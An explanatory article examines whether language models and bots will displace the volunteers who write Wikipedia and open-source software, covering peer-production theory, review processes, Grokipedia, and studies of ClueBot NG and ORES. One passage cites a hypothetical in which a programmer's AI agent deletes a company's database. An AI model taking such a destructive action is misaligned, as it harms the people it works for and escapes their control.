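# Will AI displace the volunteers who write Wikipedia and open-source software? The evidence on automating peer-produced work

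## How volunteer projects divide their work, and what displacement would mean

In peer production, people make a shared good through voluntary contributions that they coordinate outside firms and markets. The best-known products of peer production are Wikipedia, an online encyclopedia launched in January 2001, and open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. English Wikipedia alone had about 7.27 million articles in November 2026. Unpaid volunteers write most of Wikipedia and a good part of all open-source code. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write prose and code, now do some of the same work, which raises the question of whether they will displace the volunteers.

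The standard account of why peer production works comes from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler. *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (Benkler, 2002) compares it with two older ways of organising work. In a market, people follow prices, and in a firm, they follow managers. In peer production, people pick their own tasks. This helps because a person usually knows better than any manager what she is good at and has the energy for on a given evening. But people also misjudge themselves, so nearly every successful project has some form of peer review.

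Benkler gave three conditions for success. The work must divide into independent pieces. Most of the pieces must be small, so that people with little time or enthusiasm can still help. And combining the pieces, including weeding out the bad ones, must take little effort. If it takes too much, the project either fails to combine its contributions or falls under the control of whoever combines them, which removes the other volunteers' reason to contribute.

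### From draft to article on Wikipedia

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and the change goes live without prior review. A newcomer who wants to start an article can submit a draft to Articles for Creation, a queue in which experienced editors (Wikipedia's word for its volunteers) review drafts. *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process* (Samwalton9-WMF, 2025), a staff analysis from the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, lists the possible outcomes. A reviewer may approve the draft, decline it with advice on what to fix, or reject the subject as unfit for the encyclopedia. Administrators, the editors who can delete pages and block users, may also delete the draft.

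The article on the physicist Donna Strickland passed through most of these stages. On 28 March 2018 somebody who had never edited Wikipedia before drafted a short biography of her, which waited almost two months for a reviewer. The reviewer, Bradv (2018), described the case in *Strickland incident*. The draft said Strickland was co-inventor of a laser technique and a fellow of The Optical Society, which might have met Wikipedia's notability rule that a subject must have drawn enough attention to deserve an article. But its three sources were a paper Strickland had written with a colleague, a biography from a society of which she had been president, and a profile on her university's website. None was independent of her, so Bradv declined the draft and invited the drafter to the Teahouse, a help forum for beginners. The drafter has not edited Wikipedia since, and nobody else took up the draft.

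On 2 October Strickland won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and within 90 minutes another editor had created a new article, this time directly in the encyclopedia. Editors then argued at length on several discussion pages. Some senior administrators said that The Optical Society was a reliable source and that the rule for academics did not require independent sources. Bradv read that rule together with the general rule on notability, which does require them. This caution followed a 2005 scandal over a biography of a living person, after which Wikipedia tightened its rules for such articles. Bradv defended the decision but regretted not spending a few more minutes looking for better sources.

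Writing the biography was a small part of the work. Reviewers at the time faced about 4,000 waiting drafts, and several had quit over criticism of their decisions. The proportions have changed little. By Samwalton9-WMF's count, editors approved 12,209 drafts in 2024 and administrators deleted 104,986, many of which their writers had abandoned.

### From patch to release in Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991. *How the development process works*, part of the kernel's documentation, describes the stages that a change, or patch, goes through. Suppose a programmer wants the kernel to support a new power-saving mode on her network card. She works out what the change must do and posts her code to the mailing list for network developers. They reply with objections, and she revises the code and posts it again. Once the objections stop, a maintainer,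 someone with the authority to accept changes, takes the patch into his own copy of the network drivers. From there it moves to the maintainer of all networking code and into a shared test version, where conflicts with other people's patches show up.

Every two or three months, during a window of about two weeks, the senior maintainers ask Torvalds to pull their batches of patches into the official kernel. Only he can do so. He cannot read every patch. Of the more than 9,500 in version 2.6.38, he picked 112 himself, about 1%, and for the rest he relied on the maintainers below him, who in turn relied on others. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust. It can be slow because most maintainers also have day jobs, and a programmer may have to keep resending a patch that nobody objects to. After the release, her colleagues expect her to keep fixing the code.

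Many other projects handle the same exchange through a pull request, a proposed change on a site such as GitHub. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes how a contributor copies the project, changes the copy, and asks the maintainers to merge the change into the original. The maintainers may comment, ask for revisions, accept the change or reject it. Companies pay some contributors and some maintainers, so open source mixes paid and unpaid labour far more than Wikipedia does.

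### The kinds of work, and who does them

The two examples contain much the same jobs under different names.

| Kind of work | On Wikipedia | In open-source software |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Drafting, expanding and translating articles | Writing code and documentation |
| Finding sources | Locating independent publications that support a claim | Reporting faults, reproducing them, tracing their cause |
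| Checking | Reviewing drafts, patrolling new pages | Reviewing and testing patches |
| Removing damage | Undoing vandalism, tagging poor articles for cleanup | Undoing changes that break working systems |
| Discussing | Talk pages, settling disputes | Mailing lists, comments on pull requests |
| Setting rules | Notability, biographies of living people | Coding standards, terms for contributions |
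| Teaching newcomers | The Teahouse, advice with a declined draft | Review comments, tasks set aside for beginners |

Readers see the articles but little of the other work volunteers do. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, reviews earlier research on this hidden work, which found that editors spent a rising share of their effort on discussion, coordination and disputes as Wikipedia grew.

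A small core of volunteers does most of the work of every kind. English Wikipedia has about 55.7 million registered accounts, but only a little over 30,000 editors make more than five edits in a month, about 3,000 make more than a hundred, and 815 people are administrators. Open source was just as lopsided around 2000. Across roughly 3,100 projects, the most active tenth of contributors had written 72% of the code, and more than three-quarters had contributed only once.

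Newcomers join the core by doing work where existing members can see it. On Wikipedia they gain permissions gradually. According to ProgrammingGeek (2018), writing in Wikipedia's internal newspaper, any account past a low automatic threshold may review drafts by hand, but the software that speeds up reviewing requires a higher threshold and an administrator's permission. Editors become administrators through a public request that other editors judge. Many people leave at the first step. Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, in *Accept, decline, postpone*, concluded that review before publication makes newcomers to English Wikipedia less productive. The newcomer who drafted Strickland's biography in 2018 is an example of how that can happen.

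In open source, people usually start by reporting faults, then contribute code, and later maintain it. Robles and German stress that code review teaches contributors how the project fits together and shows maintainers whether they can trust a contributor's judgment. Simple tasks do not always help newcomers join. Kernel developers increasingly look down on beginners' patches that only correct spelling, because each one takes somebody's attention. Still, if machines take over a project's easy fixes, the project loses some of its chances to find new maintainers.

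### Substitution, augmentation and displacement

Substitution occurs when a machine does work that a person would otherwise have done. This has happened on Wikipedia since 2002, when the first bot (a program that edits automatically under rules set by people) appeared there. For example, a bot can correct common misspellings that an editor would otherwise have to fix. Augmentation occurs when a machine lets a person do more work, or different work, as when an editor uses a language model to translate three articles in the time that one used to take. Displacement occurs when automation leaves a project with fewer human volunteers, or volunteers with a smaller role, than it would otherwise have had.

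Substitution need not lead to displacement. When a bot takes over spelling corrections, the editor who used to make them may start checking sources instead. Displacement can also happen without substitution, for instance when reviewers quit because they receive too many machine-made submissions. Four measures help distinguish these cases.

The machine share of edits or text is the easiest thing to count, but it depends on the unit. Song and colleagues found that 55 editors on Korean Wikipedia used a translation and drafting tool built on a language model during its first ten months. Their assisted contributions made up 11.1% of new articles but 27.0% of all added content. We can't tell from either figure whether any volunteers left.

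The number of active volunteers is a better measure of displacement, but only when compared with a counterfactual, an estimate of how many there would have been without AI. English Wikipedia's editor numbers fell long before language models, so anyone who simply compared the numbers before and after AI would attribute an older decline to it. To estimate AI's effect, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period.

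Headcounts don't show how volunteers' work changes, so another measure is which kinds of work people still do. A project may keep all its volunteers but have them only check what machines write. The last measure is who accepts changes and sets the rules, and how open that group is to outsiders.

Suppose two projects have 100 volunteers each. In Project A, the volunteers write 900 pages a year, as they always have, and a machine adds 300 more, a quarter of the total. Nobody leaves. Project B allows no machine text, but 40 of its volunteers stop contributing, perhaps because its readers now put their questions to a chatbot. Project A has the higher share of machine-written text, even though only Project B lost volunteers.

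The departures from B must be compared with what would have happened without AI. If a similar project that AI had not touched lost 10 of its 100 volunteers over the same period, AI accounts for 30 of B's 40 departures. If the similar project also lost 40, AI accounts for none. Project A has lost no volunteers, but if they now spend their evenings correcting machine drafts on topics that two founders choose, their role has shrunk, which the definition of displacement also covers. Meanwhile, the 60 people left in B may still do every kind of work and vote on every rule.

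### Why volunteers stay or stop

When a machine replaces an employee, the employer decides to end a job, and the loss shows up in layoffs and wages. Volunteers are unpaid and stop when they no longer want to continue, usually without telling anyone. They may also keep doing work that a machine could do faster, so whether AI displaces them depends on what they get out of contributing.

Benkler put this into a small model. A person's reward *R* for an activity is the sum of money (*M*), enjoyment of the activity itself (*H*), and social and psychological rewards such as standing and companionship (*SP*):

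*R* = *M* + *H* + *SP*

Money matters less to people who already have enough of it or have finished work for the day. Payment can also spoil the social reward, as when a dinner guest offers the host a check at the end of the meal. People choose the activity with the highest *R*, which may pay nothing.

The model also explains why so much volunteer work is done in small pieces. Correcting one misspelling is worth something, but less than the cost of pricing the job, agreeing a contract and paying for it, so no firm would buy it. A volunteer will do it if the pleasure or the thanks outweigh the trouble. Cheap automation competes for these same small tasks. Volunteers won't necessarily lose interest, because a local historian's enjoyment of writing about her town does not depend on how cheaply a machine could do it. But her enjoyment may depend on whether anyone still reads her work, or can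 tell it from a machine's.

Programmers have further reasons to contribute, and Benkler credited the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole with the best overview of them. A programmer may fix a fault because it troubles her own computer, or work on a project because she enjoys it more than her paid job. A public record of good code can later win her the respect of her peers, a job offer or an investor's attention. This delayed reward is strongest where others can see who did what and how hard it was. Agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, weaken the signal because a polished patch no longer proves that its sender is skilled. Programmers still have reason to fix their own software, and agents make that easier.

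The social rewards depend on other people being there. When the Chinese government blocked access to Chinese Wikipedia from the mainland, contributors outside the block could still edit, but Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that they cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. Standard theory predicts that people give more to a shared good when fewer others are giving. Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop to social benefits that grow with the size of the group. The block was sudden and cut off readers as well as editors, so a slow decline in contributors may have a weaker effect. But if Project B's 40 leavers had each done an average share, the project would probably lose more than 40% of its work, because the 60 who stayed would have fewer people to write for and would do less.

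## The arguments that AI will replace volunteers, and the arguments that it will not

Wikipedia turned 25 in January 2026, and many people who wrote about the anniversary asked how much longer volunteers would keep it going. Much of what they argued also applies to open-source software.

### The case for replacement

*AI and the Wiki Wars* (2026), an essay in the online magazine Quillette, makes the fullest case that AI can do the volunteers' work. Wikipedia bans original research, so its editors only gather and summarise what others have published. The essay argues that AI can do this at least as well as people, and that an encyclopedia can therefore do without the editors. It adds that editors may argue over an article for months, while a model can weigh the evidence and decide in minutes.

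The writer tested this on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 and generates with its own model. The model made one small cut within a minute and attached a 229-word explanation. For another article, it rejected a source the writer proposed and used others that the writer agreed were better. This is good evidence of speed but weak evidence of accuracy, because one person proposed both edits and judged both results. The premise that editors only summarise is also doubtful. Experienced editors had to judge, for instance, whether Donna Strickland's sources justified an article, and they disagreed.

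Quillette's better argument is that earlier rivals failed because they copied Wikipedia's method, so each had to recruit its own volunteers and had little to offer people who already used Wikipedia. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger said in 2007 that one of them, Citizendium, would probably succeed. By April 2026 it had eight active editors and English Wikipedia had 291,274, counting anyone who had made even one edit in thirty days. A rival written by an AI model avoids this problem because it needs no volunteers. That is a reason to expect more such rivals, but it doesn't follow that Wikipedia's own editors will stop. The essay predicts that Wikipedia will survive alongside a competitor.

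According to Quillette, Elon Musk thinks all human judgment is biased, so an encyclopedia becomes more accurate the less human judgment it contains. If he is right, removing the editors is an improvement even if it saves nothing. San Antonio Observer's *Elon Musk Launches Grokipedia As An Alternative To ‘Woke’ Wikipedia* reported that Grokipedia promised "AI-verified facts" in place of human editors. But the day after the launch, *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025) reported that xAI was using Wikipedia's material to generate entries, so the entries carried over the judgment of Wikipedia's editors. Quillette concedes that the people who design the system can also build in their biases, and that outsiders cannot inspect its code.

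Another argument is that models can produce any quantity of text and code for almost no money, while people work slowly, so human output will become a negligible share of the total and human contributors will stop mattering. Hay Kranen, a developer who has worked on Wikipedia and its sister projects for 21 years, rejects that conclusion, but his estimate of what generated code costs supports the premise. MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, has roughly 3 million lines of code with all its extensions. In *Why every Wikimedian should be a toolmaker*, Kranen (2026) estimated that a cheap Chinese model could generate that much code for about 11 dollars.

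The same price gives a rough estimate of what it would cost to generate the text of an encyclopedia. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. At ten tokens a line, Kranen's figure comes to about 37 cents per million tokens. At that rate, generating five billion words of English, enough for an encyclopedia on Wikipedia's scale, would cost around 2,400 dollars. Finding and checking sources would cost far more. Kranen expects prices to rise once investors stop subsidising them, but even a hundredfold rise would bring the cost of generating the text only to about a quarter of a million dollars.

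So the premise is sound, at least for raw output. But "rounding error" describes a volunteer's share of the total, which can shrink while she does as much as ever, as it did for the volunteers in Project A. More output is also not always what a project needs. Kranen notes that Wikimedia's volunteers already have more than 4,000 software tools, many of them broken or unmaintained. Benkler's condition that combining contributions must take little effort applies here, because making contributions easier to write doesn't make them easier to check.

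Low prices may matter more for projects that do not exist yet. In late October 2026 *The Economist* published an essay arguing that people will never again build anything quite like Wikipedia. The reason, according to Fišić (2026) in *Ljudska rasa više neće nikad pokrenuti projekt kakva je bila Wikipedia*, a Croatian version of the essay, is that people will almost certainly use AI to make any future competitor. This could come true without anyone quitting Wikipedia. AI would instead displace people who might have started or joined the next volunteer encyclopedia, and counts of existing editors would not include them.

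The last argument for replacement is that volunteers are dwindling, so machines will fill the gap. Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, wrote in *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner 2026) that fewer newcomers register each year while the number of edits has grown, which leaves a smaller group doing more of the work. He does not conclude that machines will fill the gap, which would also require that they can do the missing volunteers' work unsupervised.

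The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy, quoted in The Decoder, warns that investing heavily in new content before moderation would overwhelm the editors who have to check it, though the balance "might well shift in time". English Wikipedia already has about 240 articles for every editor who makes more than five edits a month. AI that reviews contributions would help a project short of reviewers, but AI that only writes them would make the shortage worse. Language models can add to editors' checking even when they help. Song and colleagues cite research in which models made complex Wikipedia tasks easier to attempt but left editors to evaluate, verify and adapt the results.

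Even if machines do fill the gap, editors who had already left for other reasons would not count as displaced.

### What forecasters have asked

Few people have put a number on any of this. *Before 2027, will there be an AI-written competitor to Wikipedia* (2024), a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, stood at 16% in September 2025. It resolves to yes only if, on 1 January 2027, some encyclopedia other than Wikipedia meets all of these conditions:

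- It has at least five billion words of original English on roughly as wide a range of topics as Wikipedia.
- AI wrote more than 90% of the text.
- Its citations are as good as Wikipedia's or better.
- It is not a close modification of Wikipedia.
- In a random sample of at least 100 articles, the person who posed the question prefers its version to Wikipedia's late-2024 version at least 65% of the time.

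The 16% forecast was made a month before Grokipedia launched, so it is a poor guide to what forecasters think now. Whether Grokipedia could meet the conditions depends partly on the rule against modified copies, since much of its first version came straight from Wikipedia. According to Quillette, the wholesale copying had ended by the next version.

A yes answer would show that one reader prefers an AI-written encyclopedia, but Wikipedia could still have all its editors. When a commenter asked what would happen if Wikipedia itself became mostly AI-generated, the question's creator replied that Wikipedia cannot be its own competitor. The question therefore excludes the outcome closest to displacement, in which Wikipedia continues without most of its editors.

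Observers have predicted Wikipedia's end since its early years, and so far they have all been wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about new predictions. But AI systems, unlike Wikipedia's earlier rivals, do not need volunteers, so the failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem.

### The case against replacement

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that he thinks agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, according to Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*. He would not let agents edit articles, because "you can't really trust it enough". He said newer models invent fewer facts, but the problem remains "very, very bad". He has also dismissed Grokipedia as a "cartoon imitation" of an encyclopedia, according to Sen and Strumpf (2026), in *Wikipedia Founder Sees No Threat From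 Musk's Grokipedia*.

Wales's reason is that AI is unreliable, which is a weak basis for a long-term forecast. He says himself that models have improved, and each improvement weakens the case for keeping them out. A stronger argument is that people must stay in charge because somebody must answer for what a project publishes, and a machine cannot. Kranen gives the example of a programmer whose agent deletes a company's database. Her manager will not accept "the machine did it" as an excuse, and a better model would not change that.

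Wikipedia lets readers see who changed what and correct mistakes. In 2008 the philosopher P. D. Magnus tested how well errors get corrected by adding 36 factual errors to articles about historical philosophers. Editors removed more than a third of them within 48 hours, and did about as well when he repeated the experiment in 2023, according to Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25*. A reader who spots a mistake in an AI summary has no such way to fix it. Nearly two-thirds of the errors were still there after two days, though, so letting readers correct articles does not always keep the articles accurate.

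The need for a person to take responsibility also protects fewer volunteers than it seems to. Linus Torvalds is responsible for every release of the Linux kernel but picks very few of the patches himself. An editor might take responsibility for thousands of machine-written articles in the same way. If so, Wikipedia would still have someone responsible for its content after most of its volunteers had left.

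Another argument is that people can reach knowledge that machines cannot. Many good sources exist only in print or behind paywalls, and models work from what they can find online, so projects need people who can get at the rest. Grokipedia rarely cites such sources, according to a Quillette essay that otherwise favours it. The ecologist Ian Ramjohn began editing Wikipedia in 2004, when he found that its account of the government of Trinidad and Tobago, where he was born, was ten years out of date. He corrected it in minutes because he knew what had changed.

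Wikipedia's rules limit this advantage today. Ramjohn's memory of events would not be enough now if another editor asked for a source, so a local expert mostly contributes knowledge of which publications exist and access to them. AI companies can buy that access, and they have already bought print books to train models. Open-source volunteers have an advantage that is harder to buy. A programmer who owns an unusual network card can test a patch on it, which an AI agent without the card can't do.

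The Foundation's main argument is that neutrality comes from agreement among people. Albon and Zia announced its AI strategy in April 2025 in *Our new AI strategy puts Wikipedia's humans first*. Their answer to the question of when AI would replace human-curated knowledge was "We're not". They wrote that editors research, deliberate and build consensus with a care that AI cannot replace. Kranen also considers consensus Wikimedia's great strength, and adds that everyone who looks up a topic on Wikipedia reads the same article, while social media show each user what suits them.

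The dispute with Musk is partly about what neutrality means. He treats it as a property of the text. If he is right, a machine could be more neutral than any committee, and we could test this by asking readers with different opinions to compare articles. The Foundation treats neutrality as the result of a fair procedure, in which people who disagree settle on wording they can all accept. By that definition, a model's sentence would not be neutral even if it matched the editors' word for word, because the model has not gone through the procedure.

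But the procedure's fairness depends on who takes part. Quillette argues that volunteer decisions favour whoever has the most time, which usually means activists. Henner, who wants to save Wikipedia, admits that the English edition is written mostly by men from North America and Western Europe. In *Grokipedia*, a Trinity College Dublin article, the researcher Taha Yasseri accepts that Wikipedia is biased and recommends bringing in editors with more varied views. This works only if such people can be persuaded to join, and a decline in newcomers would make that harder.

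The remaining argument is that people who enjoy the work can keep doing it even if a machine can do it too. In Benkler's terms, automation lowers what the work is worth to others but may leave *H*, the enjoyment, unchanged. For example, people still play chess even though the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But chess players keep computers out of their matches and need only an opponent, while many volunteers also want readers or recognition.

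Data Phoenix reported that the Wikimedia Foundation considered a strategy centred on generating knowledge with AI but rejected it, partly because it could discourage existing volunteers. The Foundation chose instead to automate technical chores so that editors could spend their time on what they want to accomplish, according to its strategy as quoted by PPC Land. The distinction is sensible, but volunteers differ about which jobs are chores, and some editors like correcting spelling.

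### From doing the task to losing the volunteer

The argument that AI will replace volunteers because it can do their work holds only if projects adopt AI's work and the volunteers who lose their tasks leave instead of finding others. In peer production, the members decide whether to accept AI's work, and each volunteer decides whether to leave. Members may refuse the work, and LSE Impact Blog (2025) described Wikipedia's editors as still broadly resistant to generative AI.

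Wikipedia may also lose volunteers even if AI does none of their work. In *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), the writer and technologist Anil Dash argues that people who put their questions to chatbots never visit Wikipedia, so fewer of them become contributors. The Wikimedia Foundation has said much the same, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. O'Shei (2026), in *Wikipedia relied on a web that sent readers back*, adds that the remaining editors spend their hours checking machine-made text when they would rather write. For this to happen, AI must answer questions well enough to draw readers away, but it need not be able to write an article that editors would accept.

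Volunteers may also leave out of resentment. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described the "bad taste" that many contributors feel when AI companies profit from work they gave away. Some defenders of Wikipedia are reassured that the companies depend on that work, since models need fresh and accurate text to learn from. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among the firms that have signed up for the Foundation's paid data service, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*. Those payments can keep the servers running, but they give unpaid editors no new reason to edit, so the companies could still lose the volunteers they depend on.

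The seven arguments therefore need different evidence.

| Argument | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Models can do the tasks | Volunteers leave soon after a machine takes over their task | They move to other tasks, and their numbers hold up against those of an unaffected project |
| Machine output dwarfs human output | People contribute less in absolute terms as machine output grows | Only the human share falls |
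| Machines will fill the gap | Projects with few volunteers add machine-made work and stay accurate | Errors and review queues grow faster than content |
| Someone must answer for the result | Readers or projects reject accurate work that no person stands behind | One person approves thousands of articles and readers trust them as before |
| Volunteers have sources that machines lack | Machine-written articles go wrong where the best sources are in print or behind paywalls | Models with library access make no more such errors than editors do |
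| Neutrality needs human agreement | Readers on opposite sides rate negotiated articles as fairer, without knowing who wrote them | They see no difference, or prefer the machine's |
| Enjoyment keeps people contributing | Volunteers continue after a tool can do their favourite task | They stop, even though their readers and colleagues are still there |

### Positions in between

Kranen wrote his essay after Wikimania 2026, the annual gathering of Wikimedia contributors. He took his main idea from Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief designer of Deep Blue, who saw the 1997 match as a contest between two kinds of people, a performer and the makers of a tool. Kranen thinks Wikipedia's editors also face people who have learned to use machines well, and that the editors should make tools themselves. Coding agents make this possible for editors who cannot program.

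He thinks writing articles is among the least useful things editors could do with AI, and prefers tools for tedious jobs. PoliLoom, for instance, uses AI to find facts about politicians in Wikipedia articles, such as a place of birth, and proposes them as entries for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database. A person has to verify each one. His proposal would keep people responsible but change what they do. It suits editors who like building things, but those who enjoyed looking up facts would review AI suggestions instead.

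Henner is more alarmed. He calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire", because readership and registrations were already weakening. He wants people to go on writing, debating and verifying, which he says nobody can automate, while machines package the results as services that AI companies pay for, such as ratings of how well established a claim is. He gives Wikimedia until January 2028 to make these changes and find new ways to recruit contributors, though he admits the deadline is a gut feeling. He would even consider paying for some kinds of work, despite the risk Benkler saw that payment would spoil the social reward.

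Open Future (2026), reporting on a round table with Wikimedia's Swiss chapter, proposes a plan similar to Henner's, with Wikimedia as the backbone of a public knowledge infrastructure that people govern. Under both plans, Wikipedia could prosper with fewer readers of its own. It is harder to say whether it would still attract editors, since neither plan offers a substitute for readers noticing a mistake and clicking "edit".

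When *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's internal newspaper, reprinted Henner's essay, several editors objected that the original version had not prominently disclosed that he used a language model to help write it. One of them, Rhododendrites, also responded to its argument. He wrote that Wikipedia might come to look dated if it stayed human "to a fault", but that demand for "artisan information" might also grow. If Wikipedia rushed to add language models, he wrote, it might become irrelevant sooner, because it would be competing directly with companies that have more money and better technology.

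## Bots and classifiers that take over routine tasks

Bots have edited Wikipedia since 2002, so there is a long record of what happens to volunteers when a machine takes over one of their tasks. Bots rename categories, repair dead links and archive old discussions, and a few write short articles from databases. Around 2010, bots made about 16% of all edits to English Wikipedia, 10% to the Japanese edition and 30% to the French.

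By June 2024, the ten most active bots on English Wikipedia had made 65.4 million edits, according to Wikipedia's *List of bots by number of edits*. That is roughly 5% of the 1.2 billion edits made to the site by then. Bots' share of all edits since 2001 is higher because this count excludes the other bots, but these totals don't show the share for any recent year.

A bot's edit count is also a poor measure of how much volunteer work it has replaced. The busiest bot, MalnadachBot, mostly replaces outdated formatting code on old pages, which few people would have done by hand. Vandalism removal is a better measure, because editors did that work themselves before bots took over part of it.

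### How ClueBot NG scores and reverts an edit

To revert an edit is to restore the version of the page that came before it. In 2006 vandals kept inserting the name of Squidward, a cartoon character, into articles. An administrator called Tawker wrote a bot that searched new edits for such text and reverted them, as Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues recount in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012). ClueBot NG, which has run since 2010, replaced fixed patterns with machine learning. It handles an edit in five steps:

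1. The bot receives the edit from a live feed of changes.
2. It converts the edit into a set of numbers, such as how much text the editor removed, how many capital letters she added, how often her words appear in known vandalism, and how many edits she has made before.
3. A neural network, trained on edits that people had sorted into vandalism and good edits, combines these numbers into a single score between 0 and 1.
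4. The bot compares the score with a threshold. Its operators choose the threshold by running the network on sorted edits that it has not seen and finding the score at which it wrongly marks only a small, fixed fraction of the good ones.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the bot checks a few exceptions, for instance whether the editor has a long record of good work. It then reverts the edit and posts a warning on the editor's talk page, with a link for reporting a mistake.

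By mid-2012 ClueBot NG was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, with a median delay of five seconds. By June 2024 it had made about 6.4 million edits, counting both reverts and warnings.

ClueBot NG's threshold determines how many good edits it wrongly reverts in order to catch more vandalism. During the bot's trial, recorded in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the operators allowed it to revert 0.25% of good edits. Editors generally accepted this because the bot removed so much vandalism, but some were dismayed by individual mistakes. One wrote that it was discouraging for a user to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal. The operators later lowered the limit to 0.1%. They report that the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at this setting, compared with about 55% at an older, looser one.

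In data that Halfaker and Geiger published in *ORES* (2019), volunteers judged 743 of 19,445 sampled edits to English Wikipedia, or 3.8%, to be damaging. At that rate, about 38 of every 1,000 edits are damaging and 962 are good. ClueBot NG reverts 40% of the damaging edits, or 15, and 0.1% of the good ones, or one. That leaves 984 edits on the site, 23 of them damaging.

The count of 15 is probably too high, because "damaging" includes honest mistakes as well as vandalism, and the bot's catch rate is for vandalism alone. Even so, the bot removes a good part of the damage while barely reducing the number of edits people have to check. The share of bad edits falls from one in 26 to one in 43, and those that remain are harder to recognise.

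### How ORES passes doubtful edits to people

ORES, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2015, was built for this remaining work. It also scored how likely each edit was to be damaging, but it published the scores for other software to use and never edited articles itself. The best-known example of such software is RCFilters, an optional display that the Foundation built into Wikipedia's list of recent changes. It marks suspicious edits in yellow ("maybe damaging"), orange ("likely damaging") or red ("very likely damaging"). An editor looks at the marked edit and decides whether to revert it.

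The table applies ClueBot NG's published rates and the test results of ORES's English model to the same 1,000 edits.

| | Damaging edits | Good edits |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 edits | 38 | 962 |
| ClueBot NG reverts | 15 | 1 |
| ClueBot NG leaves in place | 23 | 961 |
| ORES marks as damaging | 21 | 37 |
| ORES does not mark | 17 | 925 |

If a bot automatically reverted every edit that ORES marked, it would undo 37 good edits to remove 21 bad ones, which no editor would accept. But people can check 58 marked edits far more easily than all 1,000. In practice, ClueBot NG reverts 16 edits first. If ORES would also have marked all 16, which is likely because they are so blatant, people have 42 marked edits left to check, of which only six are damaging. The 17 bad edits that ORES didn't mark stay until somebody who knows the article notices them.

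Halfaker and Geiger estimated how much labour a filter like this saves. Wikipedia's language editions together received about 290,000 edits a day. Checking them all at ten a minute would take 483 hours, the work of about 240 patrollers (editors who check recent changes) at two hours each. A reasonably good model can set aside 90% of the edits and leave almost all the blatant vandalism in the remaining 10%, which cuts the work to 48.3 hours, or 24 patrollers.

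Wikipedia never had enough patrollers to check everything, so this does not mean it lost 216 volunteers. Halfaker and Geiger describe shortages so severe that communities restricted contributions to reduce the load. English Wikipedia, for example, stopped new editors from creating articles directly. Without the classifier, most of the work it did would have gone undone or led Wikipedia to restrict contributions further.

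Volunteers could also ask for an ORES model, help define what it should detect and label its training edits in an interface that hid who had made them. The project produced 110 classifiers for 44 languages. Before ORES, only three machine-learning projects had scored every edit to a language edition in real time, and university laboratories hosted two of them. Programmers therefore had great influence over which jobs got automated. Most of the early tools were for people who fought vandalism, and tools for mentoring beginners came much later.

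Classifiers have had less success with tasks that need more judgment. SIDE, a neural network described in the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* (2025), identifies citations that may not support a claim and searches the web for better ones. For the 10% of citations it rated least verifiable, people preferred its replacement to the original 70% of the time. But Wikipedia users who tested it preferred neither source twice as often as they preferred SIDE's suggestion, so an editor would often still have to find a source herself.

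### When the bot went offline

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG stopped working four times, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated these outages as natural experiments and compared how quickly Wikipedia dealt with bad edits with and without the bot running. They measured response times separately for bots, people using semi-automatic tools, and people working without tools.

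When the bot was down, the typical time to revert an edit almost doubled. A significantly smaller share of the edits made during an outage was reverted at the time, though editors and other tools eventually dealt with those that had been missed. The bot had therefore been doing work that people could still do, but far more slowly. The delay matters because anyone who opens the page in the meantime sees the damage.

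The outages were too short to show whether the bot had displaced patrollers. If ClueBot NG had stayed off for a year, more people might have taken up the work, or the existing patrollers might have burned out. The study does show that in 2011 Wikipedia had no reserve of volunteers who could do the bot's work as quickly as it did.

### Newcomers and automated rejection

Wikipedia may have lost more volunteers because automation discouraged beginners than because it took work from patrollers. The number of people making at least five edits a month on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues investigated whether the quality of newcomers had declined or whether they were being treated worse.

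Researchers drew 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and had raters judge each person's first editing session without knowing its date. The raters sorted the newcomers into vandals, people who did damage for fun, people who meant well but achieved little, and people who made valuable contributions. The share in the last two groups, which the researchers called desirable, fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006 and then held roughly steady, so a decline in quality cannot explain the losses after 2006.

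The share of desirable newcomers who had at least one first-session edit reverted by editors or bots rose from 6.1% in the first half of 2006 to 18.2% a year later. Over the same year, the share of desirable newcomers who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover.

The researchers then estimated how a revert affected a newcomer's chances of staying, controlling for the year the newcomer joined, how much they edited and whether anyone wrote to them. Among 1,708 desirable newcomers, a revert cut the odds of staying by about 40%. A revert made with a semi-automatic tool or a bot cut the odds by a further 88%, though the data are consistent with anything from almost no extra reduction to a nearly total one. In a random sample of 100,000 newcomers, the extra reduction was 49%, a much more certain estimate, but that sample included vandals, whose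 departure is no loss to Wikipedia.

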